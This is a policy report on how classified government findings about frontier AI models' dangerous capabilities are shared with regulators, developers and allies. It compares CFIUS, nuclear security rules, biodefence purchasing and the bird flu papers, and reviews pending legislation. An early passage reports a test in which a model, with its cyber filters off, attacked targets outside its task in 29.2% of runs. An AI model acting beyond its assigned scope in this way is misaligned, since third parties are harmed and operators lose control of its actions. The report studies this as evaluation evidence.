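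In September, UK AISI published results from simulations run before GPT-6 Astra's release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. This test measured what a model might do to third parties without being asked, whereas the Mythos test measured what an attacker could achieve with a model's help. A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised on its network would care more about the Astra test, although with the filters off the result is a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour.

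#### What UK AISI keeps back

The institute does not publish everything it finds. When it released results for five models in May 2024, it identified the models by colours such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could see how capable they were but not who had made them. It has usually been more guarded about chemistry and biology than about hacking. It also tells developers privately about weaknesses in their safeguards, so they can fix them first.

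Ministers can see more than the public. According to The Decoder, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April that the government had already acted on the findings about Mythos, but he apparently did not set out everything it had done. Senior officials can learn about unpublished findings quickly through the institute's links to the prime minister's office and GCHQ. Regulators such as the Bank of England and Ofcom have no obvious legal right to those findings, though their staff with security clearance could receive a briefing.

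Parliament's access is less consistent. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, and it has complained for years that security work in other departments falls outside its oversight. UK AISI is in one of those departments. The select committee that oversees the science ministry has no routine access to classified information.

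#### Why it can publish

The difference between British and American disclosure in 2026 was mainly political, since the White House told CAISI to stop publishing and no British minister seems to have given UK AISI a similar instruction. British law on official secrets does not clearly permit more disclosure than American law, and the institutes' joint July assessment of Kimi K3 shows that similar results could be fit for publication in both countries.

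The design of the tests also helps. UK AISI ran Mythos against a simulated network, so reporting its success didn't expose any real organisation, as a report on the NSA's tests might have. An agency that wants to tell civilians what a model can do would benefit from running at least some tests on targets that nobody needs to protect. Those tests would teach it less about its own weaknesses, so it might need tests on real systems as well.

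There may also be a commercial reason. The leading developers are mostly American, so a British report on one of their models is less likely to embarrass a domestic industry that ministers want to promote. This is a guess, and Britain also has a reason to avoid embarrassing those companies, because it wants them to invest.

Because UK AISI is open about its work, state regulators in New York or California who want an independent government assessment of an American model may find more useful information on its website than on CAISI's.

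The institute can't block a release, and it depends on developers for early access. As worded, the directive of 12 June shut British testers out of Mythos 5. An insider told Techzine that UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, even though it had been one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original. If developers or the US government stop supplying the newest models, British publications will increasingly cover only older ones.

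### Sharing between allied governments

The closest intelligence partners of the United States are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes. The five countries' signals-intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades, so the NSA could quite easily send GCHQ a classified finding about an American model. A British intelligence officer might then know more about the model than the chief executive of the company that built it.

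The finding might not be shared any further, because the country that owns a secret ordinarily controls who else may see it, as with ORCON documents inside the US government. GCHQ might have to ask the NSA before telling a cleared tester at UK AISI, and again before anyone told a developer or the European Commission. This rule makes allies more willing to share, since they know a secret won't spread without their agreement, but it also means that five governments can hold a finding that no regulator has seen.

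Nuclear findings have a separate route. American law forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries except under special agreements, and Britain has had one since 1958. The NNSA might in principle be able to use it to share results from its tests of Claude with British weapons scientists, but I know of no public evidence that the two governments have used the agreement to discuss AI models. The EU has no comparable agreement.

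In June 2026 the Five Eyes partners issued a joint public statement on AI. Such statements are useful to civilians because intelligence agencies endorse them and anyone can act on them. But they must satisfy the most cautious of five governments, so they are better suited to general warnings than to results for a particular model. A regulator in Dublin or Chicago can cite one when demanding stronger defences from a bank, but would struggle to use it against an AI developer.

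Civilian testing bodies have their own channel, the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI coordinates it, and the EU's AI Office takes part. According to the Commission's action plan, the network's members develop common ways to evaluate models and exchange good practice. That could help the AI Office run its own tests, but the plan does not mention any duty for members to share their findings.

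The Commission also wants closer exchanges with NATO on the cyber risks of frontier AI. This may be promising because most EU countries belong to NATO and, according to Techzine, NATO is among the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's programme for Mythos. But NATO has its own classification rules, and it still needs an ally's consent before it can pass secrets from that ally to the AI Office.

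## How other civilian bodies use classified threat assessments

A state regulator or the EU's AI Office sees a classified American finding only if US officials choose to send it. Civilian bodies in some older fields have more dependable access to intelligence. American law gives the committee that reviews foreign takeovers an intelligence analysis within 30 days, and it lets one department spend certain funds once another department has found a threat. The US nuclear regulator uses intelligence to write a requirement that private companies can read. In 2012, a board of scientists received a classified briefing before advising publicly on whether journals should publish two papers about bird flu. All of these arrangements have gone wrong at times, in ways that matter for AI.

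### Foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments and property deals, for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the other voting members are the Secretaries of State, Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General, the US Trade Representative and the director of the White House science office. Most of them run civilian departments, so they need to learn what the intelligence agencies know about a buyer.

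Section 4565 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* gives that job to the Director of National Intelligence. Once the committee accepts notice of a deal, the director has 30 days to deliver a "thorough analysis" of any threat it poses. The analysis must include the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identify known gaps in the intelligence. Identifying gaps is valuable because a finding of no threat means little if the agencies haven't looked for one. The director can start before the committee accepts the notice, or send only basic threat information if a full analysis of the same buyer is less than a year old.

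The director is a non-voting member of the committee whose only policy role is to supply analysis. The intelligence agencies may have their own interests in a deal, for example because the company for sale supplies them. The director can report how a deal would affect the agencies, but in a separate assessment, so that the committee can distinguish a threat to the country from an inconvenience to the agencies.

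The committee then considers the threat together with how vulnerable the American business is and what would follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. Intercepted messages showing that a buyer takes orders from a foreign security service would matter a great deal if the business makes software for water plants, but hardly at all if it makes garden furniture. The committee can approve the deal, attach conditions or ask the president to block it.

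A review can take 45 days and an investigation another 45, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so the process can last 120 days. Companies sometimes withdraw a notice with the committee's permission and file it again, which restarts the process. When a case ends, the companies learn the result, and the congressional intelligence committees receive the director's analysis.

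Classified threat assessments inform decisions on foreign investment but don't settle them. In December 2024, members of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could not agree on whether Nippon Steel's proposed purchase of US Steel threatened national security. President Biden blocked the deal the following month, and President Trump approved it with new conditions in June 2025.

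#### What Ralls could see

For years the companies learned almost nothing about the case against them. Ralls Corporation, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. The sites were in or near airspace that the Navy restricts for training and bombing practice. Ralls moved one site at the Navy's request, but the new location was still inside the restricted area. The government's lawyers later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines already stood nearby.

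Ralls notified the committee of the purchase in June, answered its questions and gave officials a presentation. The committee ordered it to stop building in July, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell. Nobody told Ralls what the threat was or showed it any evidence, so it had to guess which remedy to offer, such as inspections if officials feared hidden sensors on the towers, or moving more turbines if they feared interference with aircraft.

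The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) held that this treatment violated the company's constitutional right to due process. The judges ruled that before the government takes away property in this way, the owner must at least learn of the planned action, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. They didn't know whether a rebuttal would have changed the president's mind, but thought the company was entitled to try. They also confirmed that the government could withhold classified evidence. Its lawyers had told them that the president relied on both classified and unclassified evidence.

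The law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that a lower court then ordered the committee to give Ralls the unclassified material, consider the company's written reply and send the president an updated recommendation. Ralls received 3,487 pages on 21 November 2014, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review of Chinese Investment*. That was almost 26 months after the president's order. The Mondaq copy of the same article notes that the lawsuit had not changed the decision, and the two sides settled in 2015.

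The ruling helps a company most when officials' real reasons are unclassified. If the decisive fact comes from an informant, the company could receive thousands of pages and still not see the evidence it needs to rebut. Under the current statute, judges can read classified evidence privately if they need it to resolve a challenge. They can check it from outside the executive branch, but they do so without hearing from the company, which may be the only party that knows why the evidence is mistaken.

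Part of the ruling is also relevant to short-lived orders like the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models. The committee's orders against Ralls had lapsed by the time the case reached the court, which would normally have ended that part of the lawsuit. The judges agreed to consider it because such orders expire before courts can finish reviewing them and Ralls could reasonably expect to face another. A developer could make the same argument about an 18-day export restriction if it could show it was likely to receive another.

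### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent civilian agency, licenses America's commercial reactors, which private guards defend. The NRC therefore has to tell private companies what sort of attack to prepare for without revealing what intelligence agencies know about terrorists. It does this with a "design basis threat", a description of the attack that every plant must be able to withstand. This covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb and possible help from an employee.

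The public regulations describe the threat only vaguely, for example as "several" well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons. The specific numbers are "safeguards information", a restricted category separate from classified information. To read it, plant staff must pass a background check and have a need to know, but they don't need a security clearance.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators to look for. A design basis threat instead specifies the attack and lets the plant's owner choose the defence, which may be more guards, thicker walls or earlier detection. The NRC tests that defence with mock attacks, in which a professional team tries to reach vital equipment using only the weapons and number of attackers in the description. The owner can learn from these exercises whether the defence works without learning which terrorist cell the description was based on.

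#### How intelligence becomes a requirement

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how the agency revised the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. Trained NRC staff read intelligence reports and secure databases from other agencies. The NRC gathers no intelligence itself.
2. They screen out capabilities that the description already covers or that only a foreign army would be likely to use.
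3. For each remaining capability, they consider who has used it, how often, in what sort of country and against what kind of target. A weapon common in a civil war may be hard to bring into Ohio.
4. They recommend changes to the five commissioners, who decide by majority vote.

The staff had little direct evidence, because terrorists had rarely attacked anything like an American nuclear plant. They based the number of attackers on the usual size of terrorist cells worldwide, and reasoned that a larger group would be more likely to attract attention before attacking. Intelligence officials told the auditors that they had no information contradicting this, but stressed how uncertain it was.

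The revision prompted by the attacks was finished in April 2003, about 19 months after they occurred. Plants had until the end of October 2004 to comply, so guards were working to the new standard a little over three years after the attacks.

#### Industry influence

GAO called the process generally logical, but found a weakness in the order of the steps. In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the nuclear industry, other agencies and state governments. The people still analysing the intelligence then also collected the industry's objections.

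The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute proposed and removed a number of the weapons. The institute estimated that defending against one weapon would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. Across the country's 65 sites, the initial cost would have been $65 million to $455 million, on top of the $1.2 billion that the institute said plants had spent on security since the attacks.

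NRC officials told GAO that the changes resulted from further analysis of the intelligence and from what plants could reasonably do. GAO found that the process "created the appearance" that the changes reflected what companies thought feasible rather than the threat itself, but it did not find that the industry had dictated the result. Some of the NRC staff's decisions went against the industry. For example, they kept the possibility of a violent insider despite the institute's cost estimates.

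The commissioners then removed two weapons that the staff had kept. One had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document summarising the decision gave no reason. One commissioner wrote that the weapons belonged to an "enemy of the United States". A 1967 rule, which officials wrote with Cuba in mind, exempts plants from defending against such enemies. Another commissioner accepted that the risk was growing but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably cope.

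Deciding what private guards can reasonably do is a proper job for commissioners. But they had no written criteria for it, so nobody could check whether they had applied the same standard to each weapon. The Energy Department, working from similar intelligence, set stricter requirements for its own comparable sites. The evidence about the threat evidently left a lot of room for judgement, and cost affected that judgement.

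GAO recommended that the agency have another office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. GAO's follow-up lists both recommendations as implemented. The agency now makes its first threat assessment before the threat staff hear from industry. Its response on criteria looks weaker. A 2007 rule clarified that "enemy" attacks are those that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. Congress had meanwhile required the agency to consider 12 factors when it revised the threat, including large explosives and attackers with expert knowledge of a plant, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008).

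The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would replace many detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. The agency expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs. Its chairman said in an agency announcement that the rule would focus on credible risks "without compromising security". In April, the commission had voted for security inspections that use about half the previous resources.

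Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of plant security, says the proposed changes are meant to save owners money. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) adds that some plants could drop their armed response teams and rely on local police. Lyman also says that the NRC has abolished the security office it set up after 2001, which housed the threat staff. If so, it is unclear where those staff now work and whether the separation that GAO asked for has survived. People without access to the threat information can't tell whether lighter rules reflect a smaller danger or a wish to cut costs.

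### Buying medicines against weapons

Companies have little reason to develop treatments for smallpox or nerve agent exposure, because in an ordinary year hardly anyone would buy them. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 set up a fund of about $5.6 billion over ten years so that the government could promise to buy such products before they existed. Congress tied the money to a finding by the Department of Homeland Security because it didn't want the Department of Health and Human Services to decide alone which weapons were worth preparing for.

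The Department of Homeland Security assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats using all relevant intelligence, whatever its classification. Its secretary then determines which agents present a "material threat" to the US population sufficient to affect national security. The Health Secretary decides whether the consequences for public health call for a medicine or vaccine, which products might work and how many doses to buy. Until 2016 the president also had to approve a purchase.

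The determination can be public even if the evidence behind it is secret. It amounts to one sentence about one agent, and the Health Department can act on it without proving the threat again. Health planners still need to know how many people an attack might expose, which they get from Homeland Security's more detailed assessment, but not which informant or captured document made the attack seem plausible.

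A purchase can still reveal something about the threat assessment behind it. In November 2004 the Health Department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from a small company, VaxGen, for $877.5 million. At three doses each, that was enough for 25 million people, so anyone who read the contract could see how large an emergency the planners had in mind.

That order was also the programme's best-known failure. VaxGen missed a deadline to begin a clinical trial, and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006 without receiving a usable dose. Congress's auditors later put much of the blame on an unrealistic timetable. The threat finding had served its purpose of opening the fund, but officials couldn't use it to judge whether a particular company was able to make a vaccine.

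The act sets no deadline for a determination, and an old one can remain useful for years. Homeland Security issued one for Ebola in September 2006. Congress designed determinations to release money, but a 2013 law also let the Health Department treat them as grounds for the emergency use of unapproved medical products. When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the Health Secretary relied on the 2006 determination to allow emergency use of new diagnostic tests.

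### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed a large share of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

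In December the board advised the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. It feared bioterrorism and an accidental release, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals held the papers during the debate.

The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. On 29 and 30 March the government brought the board back for a closed meeting. Members read the revised papers, questioned the researchers, and received non-public information on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

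NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's and minority's reasons, and neither set mentions the classified briefing. The majority thought Fouchier's altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper gave immediate, direct help to someone who wanted to misuse it, and doubted that health services could make much use of the data soon.

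#### What changed the board's mind

Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, attributed the board's reversal to data that emerged at the February meeting, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, disagreed in a letter that leaked in April. He wrote that the meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He charged that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Osterholm directs the university centre that runs CIDRAP's news service. The National Institutes of Health denied steering the board, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012).

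Osterholm thought the classified briefing had influenced many members, even though he called it incomplete and "useless". Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* suggests that members were also influenced by officials' conclusion that it would be too difficult to give the full details only to vetted experts. This ruled out the board's original compromise and left members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

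The votes don't show which explanation is right. The six members who opposed Fouchier's paper all supported Kawaoka's, which suggests that scientific differences between the papers mattered, such as Kawaoka's use of less dangerous strains. But every member heard the same briefing and faced the same narrowed choice, so either the briefing or the narrowed choice could have changed votes on both papers. The public can't compare Osterholm's opinion of the briefing with its contents. A short unclassified summary of its conclusion would have helped, even one that indicated only whether the officials had described a known threat or a lack of evidence.

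Part of the board's evidence was already out of date when it voted. According to Osterholm's letter, as reported in CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*, Fouchier told members at the March meeting that he had found another mutation that made it much easier to produce a virus that spread between mammals. He had left this mutation out of the paper. Osterholm warned that the board had only postponed its next confrontation with Fouchier.

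The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board had asked the government for a secure way to share sensitive research with people with a legitimate need for it. It had also urged officials to look for such dangers early in a project, before a paper was ready to print.

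### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who reads the secret part | What comes out | How long it takes | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign takeovers | Intelligence on the buyer | Committee members and cleared staff; later, the congressional intelligence committees | Approval, conditions or a presidential ban | 30 days for the analysis; up to 120 for the case | Ralls saw no evidence until it had sued and won |
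| Nuclear plants | Intelligence on terrorists' numbers, weapons and tactics | NRC threat staff and commissioners | A restricted description of the attack that plants must withstand | 19 months for the 2003 revision, then 18 for plants to comply | The threat staff handled industry objections while still analysing the threat |
| Biodefence purchasing | Intelligence on possible weapons | Homeland Security; health planners for the attack scenarios | A determination that opens a fund | No deadline; findings can last for years | The first large vaccine order produced nothing usable |
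| Bird flu papers | A classified briefing, alongside scientific and health data | Board members | Public advice to the government and journals | About four months from the first advice to the reversal | Members disagreed about the briefing, and outsiders can't judge it |

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The number of cases is probably manageable, even though AI developers release new models every few weeks. CFIUS handles hundreds of filings a year, far more than the number of frontier models. The length of each case is a bigger obstacle. A 120-day review that began when Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 would have ended on 7 October, by which time the company had already moved on to Mythos 5.1. A four-month delay matters more for a model, which may lose its lead, than for a wind farm, which can still sell electricity for twenty years.

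The intelligence part of a CFIUS case would fit more easily. The director has 30 days for it, which is also the longest period of early access that the government requests under Executive Order 14409. Analysts could plausibly also use a shortcut like the one for buyers they have recently studied. A hostile group's aims and obstacles may not change much from one model to the next, so analysts could reuse their earlier work on the group and repeat only the capability test.

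How quickly the evidence ages depends on the claim. If a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that remains true of the model, and users may later find ways to make it do more. A finding that no other model can do the same might be out of date within weeks. Confidence in a model's filters can disappear in an afternoon if someone finds a way around them. The Ebola determination lasted because the virus's danger to people was well established, whereas an eight-year-old finding about AI would describe technology that nobody still uses.

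A standing requirement like the design basis threat suits frequent releases because officials don't have to make a new decision for each product. But the NRC's commissioners expected few major changes to the design basis threat for a while after 2003, so that plants could adjust. If officials left an AI cyber threshold unchanged for that long, every leading model would probably exceed it, and it would no longer help anyone decide which models need special care. If they revised it every few months, developers would struggle to plan for it, particularly while it stays secret, whereas nuclear plant owners know what their guards have to withstand.

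The NRC can also stop a company from operating a reactor without a licence and an approved security plan. No civilian body in the United States has comparable power over AI. CFIUS has less control than the NRC, because companies can complete many deals before a review, as Ralls did. They often wait anyway, since the president can force them to sell what they bought. The threat of a later order could also persuade the developer of a closed model to wait, because the developer could be made to switch the model off. The threat is much less effective for an open-weight model or a scientific paper, because nobody can recall the copies.

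The bird flu case is the closest match on this point. No American licensing body had to approve the two papers before publication, and the journals waited voluntarily for an advisory board. But the government had funded the experiments, which gave it some influence over the researchers, and the journals weren't risking billions of dollars by waiting. If an AI company holds back a model for four months, a competitor may release one just as capable, and the company would then lose customers while doing little to protect the public.

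The older arrangements also deliver their findings to officials who can already act on them. The Commerce Secretary, for instance, is a voting member of CFIUS and would receive the intelligence director's analysis if a foreign company tried to buy an American AI developer. When his department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, no comparable rule required anyone to write him such an analysis. An NSA finding that a model is "covered" also gives Commerce no new power, whereas a material threat determination does give one to the Health Department.

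The CFIUS statute also guards more carefully against conflicts of interest among those who supply the intelligence. It gives the Director of National Intelligence no vote and puts effects on the intelligence agencies' own operations in a separate assessment. Under Executive Order 14409, by contrast, the NSA judges models that it may also want to use. An NSA analyst might sincerely judge a model too dangerous for wide release and also prefer that few others have it. The order does not require the agency to report those two considerations separately.

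## Proposals for changing who sees the findings and who decides

As of December 2026, no company or regulator has a legal right to be told if the NSA finds that an AI model is dangerous. Several bills before Congress would change how the government tests models and who can stop a release. None appears to have become law, and those still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in November. That may help sponsors who want to reintroduce their bills, though President Trump would still have to sign any that passed.

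Most of the bills require companies to tell the government more. Getting classified findings from security agencies to civilian decision-makers is a separate problem, and the proposals for solving it are less developed. Some would give more people clearance to read the findings or require agencies to share them. Others would have outsiders check the findings or put one office in charge.

### Clearing more people to read the findings

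A developer's head of safety, one or two of its directors and a few officials at each civilian agency could hold clearances and read the findings themselves. None of the main bills seems to provide for this. The idea appears mostly in practical advice, such as Levi and colleagues' recommendation that developers plan for clearances, and in NSPM-11, which directs agencies to help willing companies vet their staff.

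Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that the government should conduct AI reviews itself because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The government normally pays for background investigations. The company pays for a secure room to read the documents in and the staff to run it, which is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up. The delay is a bigger problem than the expense, since a company that applied for clearances after hearing of a risk could release its model months before receiving them.

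Officials can grant clearances quickly. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances to brief them, by secure video link from its field offices, on who was attacking their websites. Officials could brief an AI company's board the same way. But a temporary clearance covers only one briefing, so an executive with a further question the following week needs permission again.

Foreign staff are harder to give access to. The government can grant a foreign national limited access to material up to the Secret level, but it rarely does, and only when the person has unusual skills and no suitable citizen is available. If the engineer who best understands a model is a foreign national, the company might therefore have to exclude that engineer from classified discussions of what the model can do. A cleared colleague could turn the findings into instructions for the engineer, but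 this only works if the colleague understands the model almost as well.

Cleared readers also depend on the government for continued access, so a safety officer who expects to lose it after publicly disagreeing with the government has a reason to stay quiet. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide discretion over who gets a clearance. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by employees of SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because the company employed a former CISA director whom he accused of misconduct.

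Congress could make officials' access depend less on vetting by attaching it to the job. A statute could entitle the director of CAISI to see any finding about an AI model's capacity for misuse, much as members of Congress see classified material without being vetted. Doing the same for company employees would be difficult because the government doesn't appoint them and can't remove them.

If a company's board included a director with a security clearance, advice based on classified findings would pass through fewer people before reaching the board. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024. Someone with his background knows which questions to ask and whom to call, but past service doesn't give him a need to know, so the NSA would still have to decide to show him a finding. The other directors would also have to trust his account of it.

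#### Liaison officers

An agency could instead post one of its officers to a civilian body. An NSA officer working at CAISI would already have a clearance and access to the NSA's networks. When a finding arrived, the officer could tell CAISI's cleared staff that it existed, explain how much weight it deserved and draft an unclassified summary for the developer. This would cost little more than the officer's salary and a secure terminal.

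A liaison officer who relies on the NSA for promotion may be slow to press it for permission to share, though giving CAISI a say in the officer's performance review would help. Originator controls would also bind the officer. The tearline rules let someone outside the agency request a summary, but only people who know there is something to summarise can ask, and a liaison officer could at least tell CAISI to do so.

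### A duty to share

The duty in NSM-25 to share test results within 30 days disappeared as soon as a president rescinded the memorandum. A later president couldn't repeal a statute in that way. No bill with a published summary appears to restore the duty, but a workable version might read something like this:

> If an agency finds that an AI model could give significant help in causing mass harm, it shall give CAISI the finding within two days, together with a version that the model's developer may lawfully read. It shall share all other results within 30 days.

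The sentence about a version for the developer matters most, because the old rule let an agency cite classification and do nothing more. Writing that version would take up the time of analysts who would rather be testing, and they might write summaries too vague to be useful. The law would therefore need to require some minimum content, such as the kind of harm, whether the model's safeguards were switched on, and how confident the testers were.

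The executive branch could object that presidents control classified information and that Congress can't order its release. But federal law already requires that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States receive an intelligence analysis within 30 days, and another statute requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed. A duty to share findings with cleared CAISI staff would be similar. The summary for the developer would go further because a private company would receive it, but the agency would still decide how to protect its sources.

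The law could also specify who decides what to share, which Executive Order 14409 leaves open. In a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the senator reads the order as giving that decision to the NSA Director. If he is right, the NSA decides when to share even though it has the most to protect.

#### A legal basis for CAISI

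In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It would write CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that CAISI would also certify "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

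A statute would protect CAISI from being abolished by memorandum, but a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary would still be poorly placed to demand anything from the NSA. The best argument for a statute is that a legal duty to evaluate dangerous models would be much better evidence of CAISI's need to know than a press release or a Secretary's instruction.

DLA Piper warns that the draft's wording could override several state AI laws, including those on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois. State officials could then stop receiving some of the reports they have only just begun to get.

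By July Obernolte had a separate text, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would make a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules, including a secure method for auditors to submit their reports. The Under Secretary could also include procedures for sending the reports to state attorneys general who opt in, which would give states a protected channel for sensitive material that they now lack. However, the channel would carry reports about companies, and the section that creates it doesn't require any intelligence agency to share its own findings through it.

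The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is wider than the states' in that it covers help with a "cyber weapon" that isn't publicly available, which could include a person using a model to plan an attack step by step. It sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

#### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which, unlike CAISI, has its own weapons laboratories and a large cleared workforce. Developers of the most compute-intensive models would have to take part and hand over code, data or model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

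The bill provides for classified testing and directs the department to give each participant a formal report on its system. A developer would therefore be entitled to some account of the result, although the department would have to leave out anything the company's staff weren't cleared to read.

The ban on deployment enforces participation. Under the bill's wording, a developer that cooperated fully and then received an alarming report would still be in compliance. This makes the bill less severe than it sounds and leaves the hardest question, what to do about a dangerous result, to a plan the department would later send to Congress. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that a year after the bill's introduction, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

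#### Reports to Congress and the annual bills

Congress could also require a regular report on AI testing "in unclassified form, with a classified annex", the usual wording in defence and intelligence legislation. Agencies already know how to write such reports, so the requirement would add little work. But an agency could comply by putting everything of interest in the annex and giving the public only generalities.

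Congress can limit this by listing what must appear in the open part. The list could include how many findings the agencies made, how many they shared with the developer and how many days each took. An attacker would learn almost nothing about a benchmark from those numbers, but readers could see whether the channel worked. With only a handful of covered models a year, someone might guess even from a count which company had a problem, so the agencies might need to combine two or three years in each report.

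The annual intelligence bill would be a natural place for either rule. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported on 20 May, has a section on the scope of the Director of National Intelligence's responsibilities for sharing intelligence. The bill was written before Executive Order 14409 and the repeal of NSM-25, so Congress would have to amend it to respond to them. Congress often includes the intelligence bill in the annual defence bill and passes both in December. No final version for 2027 seems to have become law by the start of this month.

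In the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, apparently for the defence bill, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about AI security risks in good faith or coordinate to reduce those risks, including through delay. Without an exemption, two developers that agreed to postpone their models could be accused of collusion. The exemption would also help people without security clearances compare what they know. But it covers exchanges between non-federal bodies, so it would not give them any classified results. Rivals might also cite security to slow down a competitor.

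### An independent check on the agencies

In an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu accepts that the cyber benchmark will stay secret but objects to the NSA Director both setting the standard and applying it. If the standard is badly designed, the Director is the person least likely to notice, and no outside expert can catch the error.

Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and none involves cloud services. A model that is excellent at breaking into cloud services would score below the threshold. The NSA would correctly report that the model wasn't covered, and anyone who relied on that result would underestimate the danger.

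Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are organisations, usually run by universities or non-profits, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. She names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
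- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

They already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess.

The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which an assessor examines a product's security and federal officials then decide whether to authorise it. She concedes that another stage would take time and money but thinks both are manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

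Liu's assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. All four centres have defence sponsors, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu counts the centres' working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage because they could start quickly, but those relationships are a weakness for checking the NSA. Choosing a centre with a different sponsor would help, as would having someone outside the Defense Department make the appointment.

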